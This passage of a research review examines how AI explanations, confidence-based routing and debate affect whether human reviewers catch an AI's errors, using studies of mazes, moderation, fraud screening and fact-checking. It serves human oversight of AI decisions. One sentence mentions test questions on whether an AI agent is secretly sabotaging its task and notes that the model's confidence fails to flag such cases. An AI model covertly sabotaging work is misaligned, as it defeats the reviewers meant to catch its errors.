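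| Help | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with its predicted probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the language model's explanations, they agreed with the AI more often when it was right and recovered more often when it was wrong. Persuasion alone cannot produce both effects. Judging from the figures, the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people did better than the AI with these explanations and worse without them. Even with the explanations, they missed more than half of its errors.

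The benefit likely arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to answer it. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and notice where the argument fails. A screener who reads that a proposal lacks originality has no such text to check the claim against, and would need to know what other ventures have tried.

Marusich and colleagues' tasks also had correct answers, but their narratives did not improve accuracy. For a stated reason to help, the reader must also be able to test it with the material and knowledge available, and must think the test worth the effort. Source material shown without any argument may support such testing better than a narrative does.

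Relevant expertise can supply the missing knowledge. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to AI help even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. At MIT Solve, experts were no less susceptible than other screeners. But they counted as experts because of their connection with the organisation, and knowing it well may not help them predict which early ideas will succeed.

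A refund decision can involve both objective and subjective judgments. "Refused: the claim came after 45 days" gives a reviewer a date to check. "Refused: the customer's account of the damage is unconvincing" is closer to the subjective rejections at MIT Solve, and a fluent paragraph supporting it could lead the reviewer to uphold a refusal they would otherwise have reversed. An operator could show the first reason immediately and hold back the second until the reviewer has read the customer's account and recorded a verdict. Participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's study also decided alone before seeing any advice, but neither that study nor the MIT Solve study tested whether this order protects people from a persuasive rationale.

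## When checking the reason is cheaper than doing the task: mazes, moderation and fraud

A reviewer can check the reason "Refused: the claim came after 45 days" in seconds by comparing two dates, while investigating the same claim from scratch might take six minutes. This difference in time is the strongest argument for rationales, because reviewers should be more willing to look for errors when finding them takes less effort.

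*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, proposes this cost-benefit account, which treats overreliance as at least partly a choice. One of its examples of an explanation that saves little effort is a list of a meal's ingredients, because estimating calories from the list takes about as much work as estimating them from a photograph.

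### When a check is worth the effort

On this account, a reviewer will check a decision if:

chance that the decision is wrong × effort the reviewer would spend to avoid an error > effort of the check

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one refund decision in five is wrong, and would spend ten minutes to avoid approving a wrong one. Checking a decision is then worth up to two minutes. If a rationale cuts the check from six minutes to three, the reviewer will still skip it, whereas cutting it to one minute makes checking worthwhile every time. People don't calculate so exactly, but the example shows why a modest time saving may not reduce overreliance at all.

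The time a reviewer will spend on a check also falls as the agent improves. If only one decision in fifty is wrong, the same reviewer will spend no more than 12 seconds, so the agent's reasons must be even quicker to verify. The limit also depends on what the reviewer personally stands to lose. A wrong refund costs the shop £40, but the reviewer may lose nothing if nobody notices.

### Finding the way out of a maze

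The researchers tested their theory with mazes, which let them vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. Participants had to say which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

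| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggestion alone or with a highlighted route, in small, medium and large mazes | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes only |
| 2 | 170 | Highlighted route or the same route in words | Overreliance was higher with words in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 31 | How conspicuous the AI's mistake was, in large mazes | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the mistake was most conspicuous |
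| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct large maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The pay that people could give up to get an explanation | People gave up more for explanations that saved more effort |

The small mazes had 10 squares on each side and the large ones had 50. Small mazes were easy to solve without help, so a highlighted route saved little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the route to reduce overreliance in medium mazes as well, but found no clear difference. In large mazes, the route also raised overall accuracy, which suggests that people became better at spotting errors, not just more suspicious.

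The second study is a problem for anyone who wants agents to explain themselves in sentences. The written route ("left, up, right" and so on) did no better than the suggestion alone at any maze size. It contained the same information as the highlighted route, but readers had to trace it onto the maze step by step. It also did no detectable harm, so people don't seem to have taken the mere presence of a reason as a sign that the answer was right. A list of turns is unusually laborious to use, and a written reason such as "the claim came after 45 days" is much easier. Still, the evidence here that explanations reduce overreliance comes from a line drawn on the maze, which people could compare directly with the walls.

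In the third study, one display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who used it never accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three, for a total of 45 decisions. The display also depended on software that recognised illegal moves. An operator with such software could test every route automatically and send only those with illegal moves for human review.

Money also had an effect, but easier checking seemed to matter more. In the study's statistical models, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents had an estimated effect of 0.93 on overreliance, while adding the highlighted route had an estimated effect of 2.47. The comparison is rough because each person worked under both bonuses but saw only one kind of help.

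The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice until the two options were about equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one. In a medium maze, 100 credits were worth ten cents. In this study, people preferred the format that had led to less overreliance. Choices that cost people money may be more informative than the satisfaction ratings in earlier experiments.

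These results come from a low-stakes puzzle that some participants enjoyed. The explanation for a wrong answer always showed a visibly broken route, whereas a refund agent can support a wrong decision with a true statement. The researchers had also run two studies using questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because the effect did not look large, and they did not report the figures. They suspect the task was too easy, because people could skim five paragraphs for the relevant words.

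Even a short explanation can take more time to check than a reviewer has. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which clinicians had no time to study the reasons behind predictions for individual patients. The clinicians asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation, which they would need to read only once.

### Reasons that settle the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more broadly, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border. Similarly, a route through a maze can be slow to find but is quick to check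 once it is highlighted.

If people can check perfectly, they can accept every correct answer and solve the remaining cases themselves:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + (1 − AI accuracy) × human accuracy

With the overall figures from the maze experiments, this would be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.835 = 0.967, or about 97%, well above what the person or the AI could achieve alone. Researchers call such an improvement over both "complementary performance". The formula assumes that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest.

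Fok and Weld looked for complementary performance in published experiments covering 29 tasks. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. They also achieved it in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they had done as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This split is less conclusive than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. One of their classifications is also questionable. They count written reasons for a set of logical-reasoning questions as impossible to verify, but in the LSAT experiment described earlier, a language model's explanations helped people recover from more of the AI's errors. Whether people can verify a reason may depend on how well it is written and who reads it.

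Two explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both highlight words in a text. The highlighted phrase "born in Ulm" in a trusted source is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born. But a reader could check every highlighted word of praise for a film's special effects and still wrongly accept that the review is positive, because the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

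An explanation can also verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the task is to find the nearest exit, a valid route to one exit isn't enough, because the reader also needs the shortest routes to the others. The same limits apply to an agent's decisions:

| Agent's rationale | What a reviewer can establish from it |
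|---|---|
| "Approved: receipt attached, dated 3 May" | The customer has a receipt with that date |
| "Refused: no receipt found" | Very little, because the receipt may be somewhere the agent did not look |
| "Chose this courier because it was the cheapest, at £6" | The price, but not that other couriers charge more |
| "Chose this courier at £6; the other two quotes were £8 and £9", with the quotes attached | That it was the cheapest of the three |

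A decision can be right even when the reason given for it is wrong, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in the reason must either investigate the decision from scratch or risk overturning a good one. Some outcomes can't be verified at the time of review. For example, no explanation can establish whether a defendant will reoffend, although it may reveal that a prediction used the wrong person's record.

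Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of overreliance, which counts accepting an AI's answer as overreliance whenever the answer turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, accepting the AI's answer is a good strategy even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This view is fair to the reviewer, but the operator still bears the consequences of the error. An operator that finds many such errors should improve how it selects decisions for review before blaming the reviewers.

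### Policy text and tags for content moderators

Professional moderators on a social network already know the rules and judge most posts quickly, so an explanation can save them less effort than it can save someone checking a large maze. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations could still make moderators faster.

The researchers asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. Each moderator saw 800 posts on their own, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words tagged and labelled to show how they broke the rule. Across moderators, the researchers varied the order of the formats and showed each set of posts in all three.

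Suppose a gardening forum bans insults based on what people grow, and a member writes, "Lovely show on Saturday, but tulip growers are peacocks."

| Format | What the moderator sees with the post |
|---|---|
| Policy text | "Content that insults a person or group because of what they grow, including by comparison with animals" |
| Tags | "tulip growers" marked as the target and as a protected group; "are peacocks" marked as a comparison with an animal |

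The policy text would be the same for thousands of other posts, so, like a placebic reason, it gives almost no information about this one. The moderator must still find the words that break the rule. The tags mark those words, so the moderator can immediately judge whether the label fits.

Policy text made no difference to speed (an estimated 0.02 seconds per post), while tags saved 1.34 seconds from an average of 18.14, or 7.4%. Neither format significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on posts with wrong explanations. That is reassuring, but the study could have missed a small loss of accuracy, and Calabrese and colleagues had to score these professionals against labels from crowdworkers.

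Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tags. Sixty percent said they had used the tags consistently, but only 8% said the same of the policy text, while 80% said they had looked at it when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored it. Unlike the people who judged the fat content of meals, the moderators preferred the format that helped them most.

Individual moderators' results varied around the average. Nine became significantly faster with tags, thirteen showed no significant change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had seen the tags first. The posts differed from those the moderators usually handled, so they may have been slower at first in any format while they adjusted to the material. Some moderators also said that they still had to read the whole post for context, which limits how much time tags can save.

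At the original speed, judging a million posts takes about 5,040 hours. The tags would save about 370 of those hours, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 550 given the statistical uncertainty. If the moderators spent the saved time on more posts, they could judge about 1.08 million.

That gain is useful for a large platform, but it would barely change the share of decisions that people review. If the refund shop's staff had time to check 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, the same proportional saving would let them check about 1,080, leaving 89% unchecked. An agent's trace can be much longer than a social media post, so a good summary might save more reading.

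The explanations in this experiment were also better than an operator could count on. People had written the correct ones for an existing dataset, and the researchers deliberately created the wrong ones. By design, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke them but had a wrong one, and 10% did not break them. The best published model for producing such tags had scored 53% in 2022 on F1, a measure that combines the share of correct tags a model finds with the share of its tags that are correct. Current models may do much better, but an operator would have to measure their accuracy before expecting the same saving. The moderators complained about the mistakes even though most explanations were correct.

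### Feature lists for fraud analysts

An online shop that screens payments for fraud already uses selective review. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied one such system in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. A model gave each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approved the 82.1% of purchases that scored below 500 and rejected the 3.2% that scored above 617. Human analysts reviewed the rest. The model was least certain about these purchases, so they are a demanding test of whether explanations help.

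Three professional analysts, the shop's entire internal team for this work, reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The explanations came from three popular methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which estimate how much each feature of a purchase raised or lowered its score. Analysts saw the six most influential features, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if away from it. In two further conditions, one showed randomly chosen features and the other showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

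| What analysts saw besides the purchase details | Average time (seconds) | Fraud caught | Revenue lost to wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.2 | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Risk score | 51.3 | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 38.7% | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 38.7% | 9.0% |
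| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.7% |

The last column gives the lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned, including expected future business. Missing a $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss because of surcharges, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase counts as an $80 loss, which combines a 50% chance of losing the sale ($50) with a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business ($30). Accuracy would be a poor measure because only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so approving everything would be right 85% of the time.

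The score alone saved about 28 seconds per purchase. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer cases, 2.2% instead of 5.9%, because the researchers counted ten extra minutes for each escalation.

None of the three methods significantly improved decisions beyond the score alone, and analysts took significantly longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Analysts caught a smaller share of fraud with every kind of explanation. These differences were not significant for the three real methods, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, so the study could have been too small to detect a decline.

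Analysts nevertheless felt more confident with the real explanations: they said they were sure of between 27% and 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were less confident when shown random or irrelevant features, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this did not help them tell fraud from genuine purchases.

A feature list shows what moved the risk score, but not whether the cardholder made the purchase. An unfamiliar delivery address might raise the score both for a thief and for someone sending a birthday present. A senior analyst might have to phone the customer to find out, and the feature list does not shorten that call. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data. One said that when an explanation made no sense, ignoring it made the work faster.

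An earlier study of analysts at the same shop, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases in the earlier study were fraudulent, analysts couldn't escalate, and the researchers counted both kinds of error equally. The later study is closer to the real job, but it had only three analysts. They saw the conditions in a fixed order without learning how well they had done, so practice may have affected the comparison.

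Chen and Talwalkar, who also worked on the fraud study, describe a study in which participants had to match submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made participants more confident but made their decisions worse. Highlighting similar phrases in the submission and the candidate reviewer's profile led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or no explanation, apparently because it showed participants the material they needed to compare. The participants were stand-ins doing a simplified task, so the method still needs to be tested with people who assign real reviewers.

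### Choosing not to see the reason

Reasons can't reduce overreliance if reviewers choose not to read them. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested when people make that choice. Chan's plan, registered in September 2025 as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes people choosing whether to approve both of two real $10,000 loans or only one. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part online. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%.

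Participants could choose whether to see this prediction and whether to see its explanation. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others could earn $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender as a sign of risk.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than others to see the prediction and more likely to skip the explanation. Altiorem puts the increase in skipping at 8.8 percentage points, a relative increase of 19.5%. These figures imply that about 45% of people on fixed pay also skipped the explanation, so the bonus accounts for only part of the avoidance.

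Chan interprets this as people avoiding information that would make a profitable decision uncomfortable. When the explanation revealed that race and gender had played a part, people were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that the gap between the two groups almost vanished when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, though Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, says more cautiously that the effect "faded". This counts against a rival interpretation, that people paid by repayment had no use for a reason once they knew the risk, because they should then have skipped explanations just as often when those details were hidden.

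Reading the explanation took little time, but it could force people to choose between their bonus and their sense of fairness, a conflict that the maze experiments did not include. A reviewer whose pay depends on clearing many refund claims may face a similar conflict, since opening an explanation could reveal a problem that takes an hour to resolve. An operator could display every explanation automatically so that nobody can avoid it. However, screeners at MIT Solve corrected fewer of GPT-4's wrongful rejections when its reasons were displayed automatically than when they saw no reasons.

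People may also skip a useful explanation because they don't realise how it would help. In a second experiment, which had no fairness conflict, the AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

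This information made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the rating, participants had good reason to disregard the rating, but if something else had caused it, the certificate gave them no such reason. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. A reviewer who knows that the shop's system lost some receipts in May could make the same mistake and reject a claim without opening the rationale, "no receipt found".

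## Fact-checking with human review of the uncertain cases

The online shop in the fraud study sent its analysts only the purchases that a model had scored as uncertain, but the researchers tested only the explanations, not this selection. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested selection and human review together. An AI system labelled sentences as accurate or inaccurate, people labelled those for which its confidence was lowest, and the researchers varied the help that people received.

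The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", in an answer about green lakes. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority label as correct.

### Confidence from repeated answers

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that is now several generations old, on fact-checks that people had written. The resulting AI rater works in five steps:

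1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for support or contradiction.
3. It selects word-for-word quotes from the search results as evidence.
4. It explains in writing whether the evidence supports each claim, and labels the claim.
5. It labels the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, the evidence might include a quote from a health website giving an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another from a US government table listing 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. The AI would then conclude in its written reasoning that strawberries are a good source. A reader could reach the same conclusion from the two quotes alone.

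The researchers did not ask the model how sure it was. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common label. The confidence score measures how far the outputs agreed:

confidence = outputs with the most common label ÷ all usable outputs

With two possible labels, the score lies between 0.5 and 1. The researchers sent sentences scoring 0.62 or lower to people for labeling. For example, if 20 of 33 usable outputs agree, the score is 0.61 and people label the sentence, but if 21 agree, the score is 0.64 and the AI's label stands.

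Similarly, an operator could run a refund agent several times on each claim before it pays anyone. This would multiply the compute needed for every decision, and it would not work for steps that the agent can't safely repeat.

### What the routing achieved

In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people recruited online labelled the sentences without help from the AI, though they could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 labels on average. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and people's majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences with low confidence scores, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's labels for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone.

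Jain and colleagues do not report how many errors fell on each side of the cut-off, but the rounded percentages they published are enough to estimate the counts.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 125 |
| Confidence of 0.62 or lower | 280 | 169 | 111 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 236 |

The totals follow by adding the 1,513 correct labels that nobody reviewed to the correct labels on the other 280:

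- AI alone: 1,513 + 169 = 1,682 correct, or 87.7%
- People label the 280: 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 correct, or 89.3%
- Perfect reviewers label the 280: 1,513 + 280 = 1,793 correct, or 93.5%

People opened 15% of the sentences, which contained 47% of the AI's errors. A random selection of 280 sentences would have included only about 34 errors, so selecting by confidence included more than three times as many. The other 125 errors were in sentences that nobody opened, so even perfect reviewers would reach only about 93.5% accuracy.

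Sending more sentences to people would not have solved this. The same figures imply that on the 1,638 sentences the AI was confident about, people's majority vote was right about 82% of the time and the AI about 92%, so people would have added more errors than they fixed. The combination beat the AI alone only when the cut-off was below about 0.74.

There is a simple condition for when review does more good than harm. In a later wave, individuals without help gave the correct label for 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had got wrong, and an incorrect label for 28.7% of those it had got right. Replacing the AI's labels with theirs improves accuracy if:

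share of AI labels that are wrong × 0.615 > share that are right × 0.287

This holds when at least 32% of the opened labels are wrong. About 40% of the labels on the 280 uncertain sentences were wrong, compared with about 8% on the rest.

The experiment selected sentences for human review using only confidence, not the reasoning that the AI wrote out for every sentence, so it provides no evidence that rationales help with selection. Its error rates do suggest that, to pick out a group with 32% errors from sentences with 8% errors, a feature of the reasoning would have to be between five and six times as common in wrong decisions as in right ones. For the hedges and questions that Poelitz and colleagues measured, that ratio was about 2 or less.

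The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. The best cut-offs in a later wave fell in a similar range, which is reassuring, but that wave used the same sentences.

### Tasks where confidence does not find the errors

Routing by confidence worked much less well in a follow-up that Jain led. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. They left out one set that the AI had almost mastered. On the remaining 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority vote 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone.

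A perfect selector could have added more than that, almost nine percentage points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions. But GPT-5-mini was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the three sets of questions about deception, its confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however the researchers measured it. One of those sets asks whether an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its task, which is close to what an overseer of agents needs to know.

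On some of these tasks, people spotted patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine technical operations. A selector that recognised the type of case might therefore do better than one that relies on confidence, but Xu and colleagues have not tested one. Their study was also too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably, and the participants were not experts in the subjects.

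### Nine ways to help the reviewers

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was less accurate than they were. They divided reviewers into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" in which the AI argued in one full output that the sentence was accurate and in another that it was inaccurate.

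In the table, "evidence" means the selected quotes, "reasoning" means the written explanation of how they bear on each claim, and "judgment" means the AI's label. Everyone who saw evidence also saw the search results. The table compares results with those of people who had no help, who were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
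|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No significant change |
| Judgment | Higher | No significant change |
| Judgment and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | Higher (86%) | Lower |
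| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The display of search results with quoted evidence was the only one that helped people when the AI was right and didn't leave them even slightly worse off when it was wrong. Showing the reasoning and judgments as well helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. This happened even though every display warned people in several places that the AI's fact-check could be misleading.

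The accuracy figures give approximate counts for a typical person labelling all 280 sentences. For the display with reasoning and judgments, the calculation uses the overall accuracy of 69.8%, which implies that people were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong.

| Help | AI errors corrected, of 111 | Right AI labels lost, of 169 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and evidence | 71 | 35 | 36 |
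| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Showing people the evidence barely changed how many errors they corrected. It helped mostly with sentences that the AI had labelled correctly and that people working alone had often got wrong. When shown the reasoning and judgments, people kept even more of these correct labels but corrected 18 fewer errors than they did without help. That is a bad result for an operator who reviews decisions mainly to catch an agent's mistakes, even though the net gain is slightly better than with no help.

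Giving reviewers evidence also makes it worthwhile to check less suspicious cases. With these accuracy figures, review does more good than harm once about 24% of the reviewed labels are wrong, compared with 32% when reviewers have no help.

The advantage of evidence is less certain than it may appear from the table. People who saw the evidence were right on 73.3% of the 280 sentences overall, against 67.3% for those without help (p = 0.023). This difference would not be significant under a strict correction for multiple tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.006 because there are nine displays to compare. The evidence display was significantly better than only two of the other displays, the debate and the judgment with confidence.

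Jain and colleagues suggest why quotes might help even when the AI chose the wrong label. The AI may have found the right sources and then misread them, in which case people who saw only the sources could draw the correct conclusion. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the final label was right and did not check the quotes separately, so they don't know how often this happened.

### Why selection changes which help is best

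Fact-checkers can work faster from an explanation than from sources. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check difficult claims, half of which were false. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, others read an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages, and a comparison group saw only the claims.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
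|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared here |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Selective review sends people the cases where an AI is least reliable, so the overall accuracy and speed results, which favor explanations, may not apply to it. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims. If the rates in the table stayed the same, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than passages only when the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences that people reviewed. With the AI right that often, the same rates would lead to 69% accuracy with passages and 66% with explanations.

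The corresponding break-even point for Jain and colleagues' displays is about 74%. They found that, at higher confidence levels, some fuller displays helped more than evidence did, but the AI was so accurate on those sentences that the operator would do better to accept its labels without review.

As the selection of cases for review improves, the AI will be wrong about a larger share of the cases people open, and its arguments will mislead them more. An experiment that shows people a random mixture of cases can therefore favour the wrong display.

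In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw both the passages and the explanation relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw only the explanation. However, they were no more accurate than people who saw only the passages.

### Time, money and practice

Every form of help in the Google DeepMind study slowed people down, and search results alone took the longest. The evidence display led to better labels but took more work, perhaps because people followed the links and read the pages. It therefore does not let people review more decisions in the same time.

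Paying participants for accuracy had little effect. Some could double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their labels were correct. Among participants working without help, those offered the bonus were more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The bonus also failed to reduce overreliance on the display with reasoning and judgments, whereas a larger bonus had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. Trying harder can help people spot a wrong route through a maze, because the route visibly crosses a wall, but they can try harder to assess a wrong argument about a fact and still find it convincing.

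The highest published total, 91.3%, comes from a further wave with the evidence display. The researchers opened this wave to everyone who had taken part before, to get enough labels per sentence for a majority vote. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%, or about 237. Adding the AI's 1,513 correct labels gives 91.2%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

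People produced about 15 labels an hour, and each of the 280 sentences received about six labels, so this accuracy required roughly 110 hours of human work. The net gain over the AI alone was 67 correct labels.

The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% also can't be credited to evidence alone, because the 89.3% came from the first wave, when people had less practice. For the last wave, the researchers drew on the same pool of people, who had by then done more fact-checking for this team and others. With that practice, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

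| Help for practised reviewers | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display made individuals less accurate on the uncertain sentences (70.0% with it, 74.1% without it, p = 0.004). Routing still worked, since all four totals are higher than the AI's 87.7%. But for practised reviewers, almost all of the gain came from choosing which sentences they saw.

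Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as reviewers improve. Experienced reviewers may already know how to find good sources, so the AI's quotes save them little work, while its conclusions can still lead them to a wrong label. The study did not follow the same individuals across waves, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker reviewers dropping out. Either way, an operator who tests a display on new staff should test it again once they have experience.

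### Arguments for both sides

A debate should in principle protect people from a one-sided rationale, because each argument exposes weaknesses in the other. In the Google DeepMind study, the debate removed the overreliance caused by a single full output, but people also gained nothing from the AI's correct arguments. They were right on only 64.9% of the uncertain sentences, the lowest figure for any display. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both answers.

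Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Each participant recorded a first answer, then questioned either two AI debaters over three rounds or a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer half of the time.

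Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Much of the difference came from people who had started with the right answer. When the single adviser argued against a correct first answer, people kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser.

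Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with claims about little-known technologies. They tested 507 people in five experiments, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. A single adviser did not improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

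These results are compatible with debate performing poorly in the Google DeepMind study because the comparisons differ. Rahman's and Carro's teams compared people's final answers with their first impressions, and compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. The reviewers in the Google DeepMind study could research each sentence online even without the AI's help, so debate had less to add.

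Si and colleagues showed some participants ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim side by side. These participants overrelied on ChatGPT less than those shown a single explanation. However, they were no more accurate than those who read the Wikipedia passages, which is the comparison that matters most to an operator who has the source material.

Offering two possible answers, each with an explanation, has a similar weakness. When Xu and colleagues tried this on questions where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. People tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion even when the second was correct.

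Debate may be most useful when a reviewer has no source that settles the question. But each debate session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 11 minutes, longer than the six minutes it took to investigate a refund claim unaided in the earlier example.

### When people open the evidence

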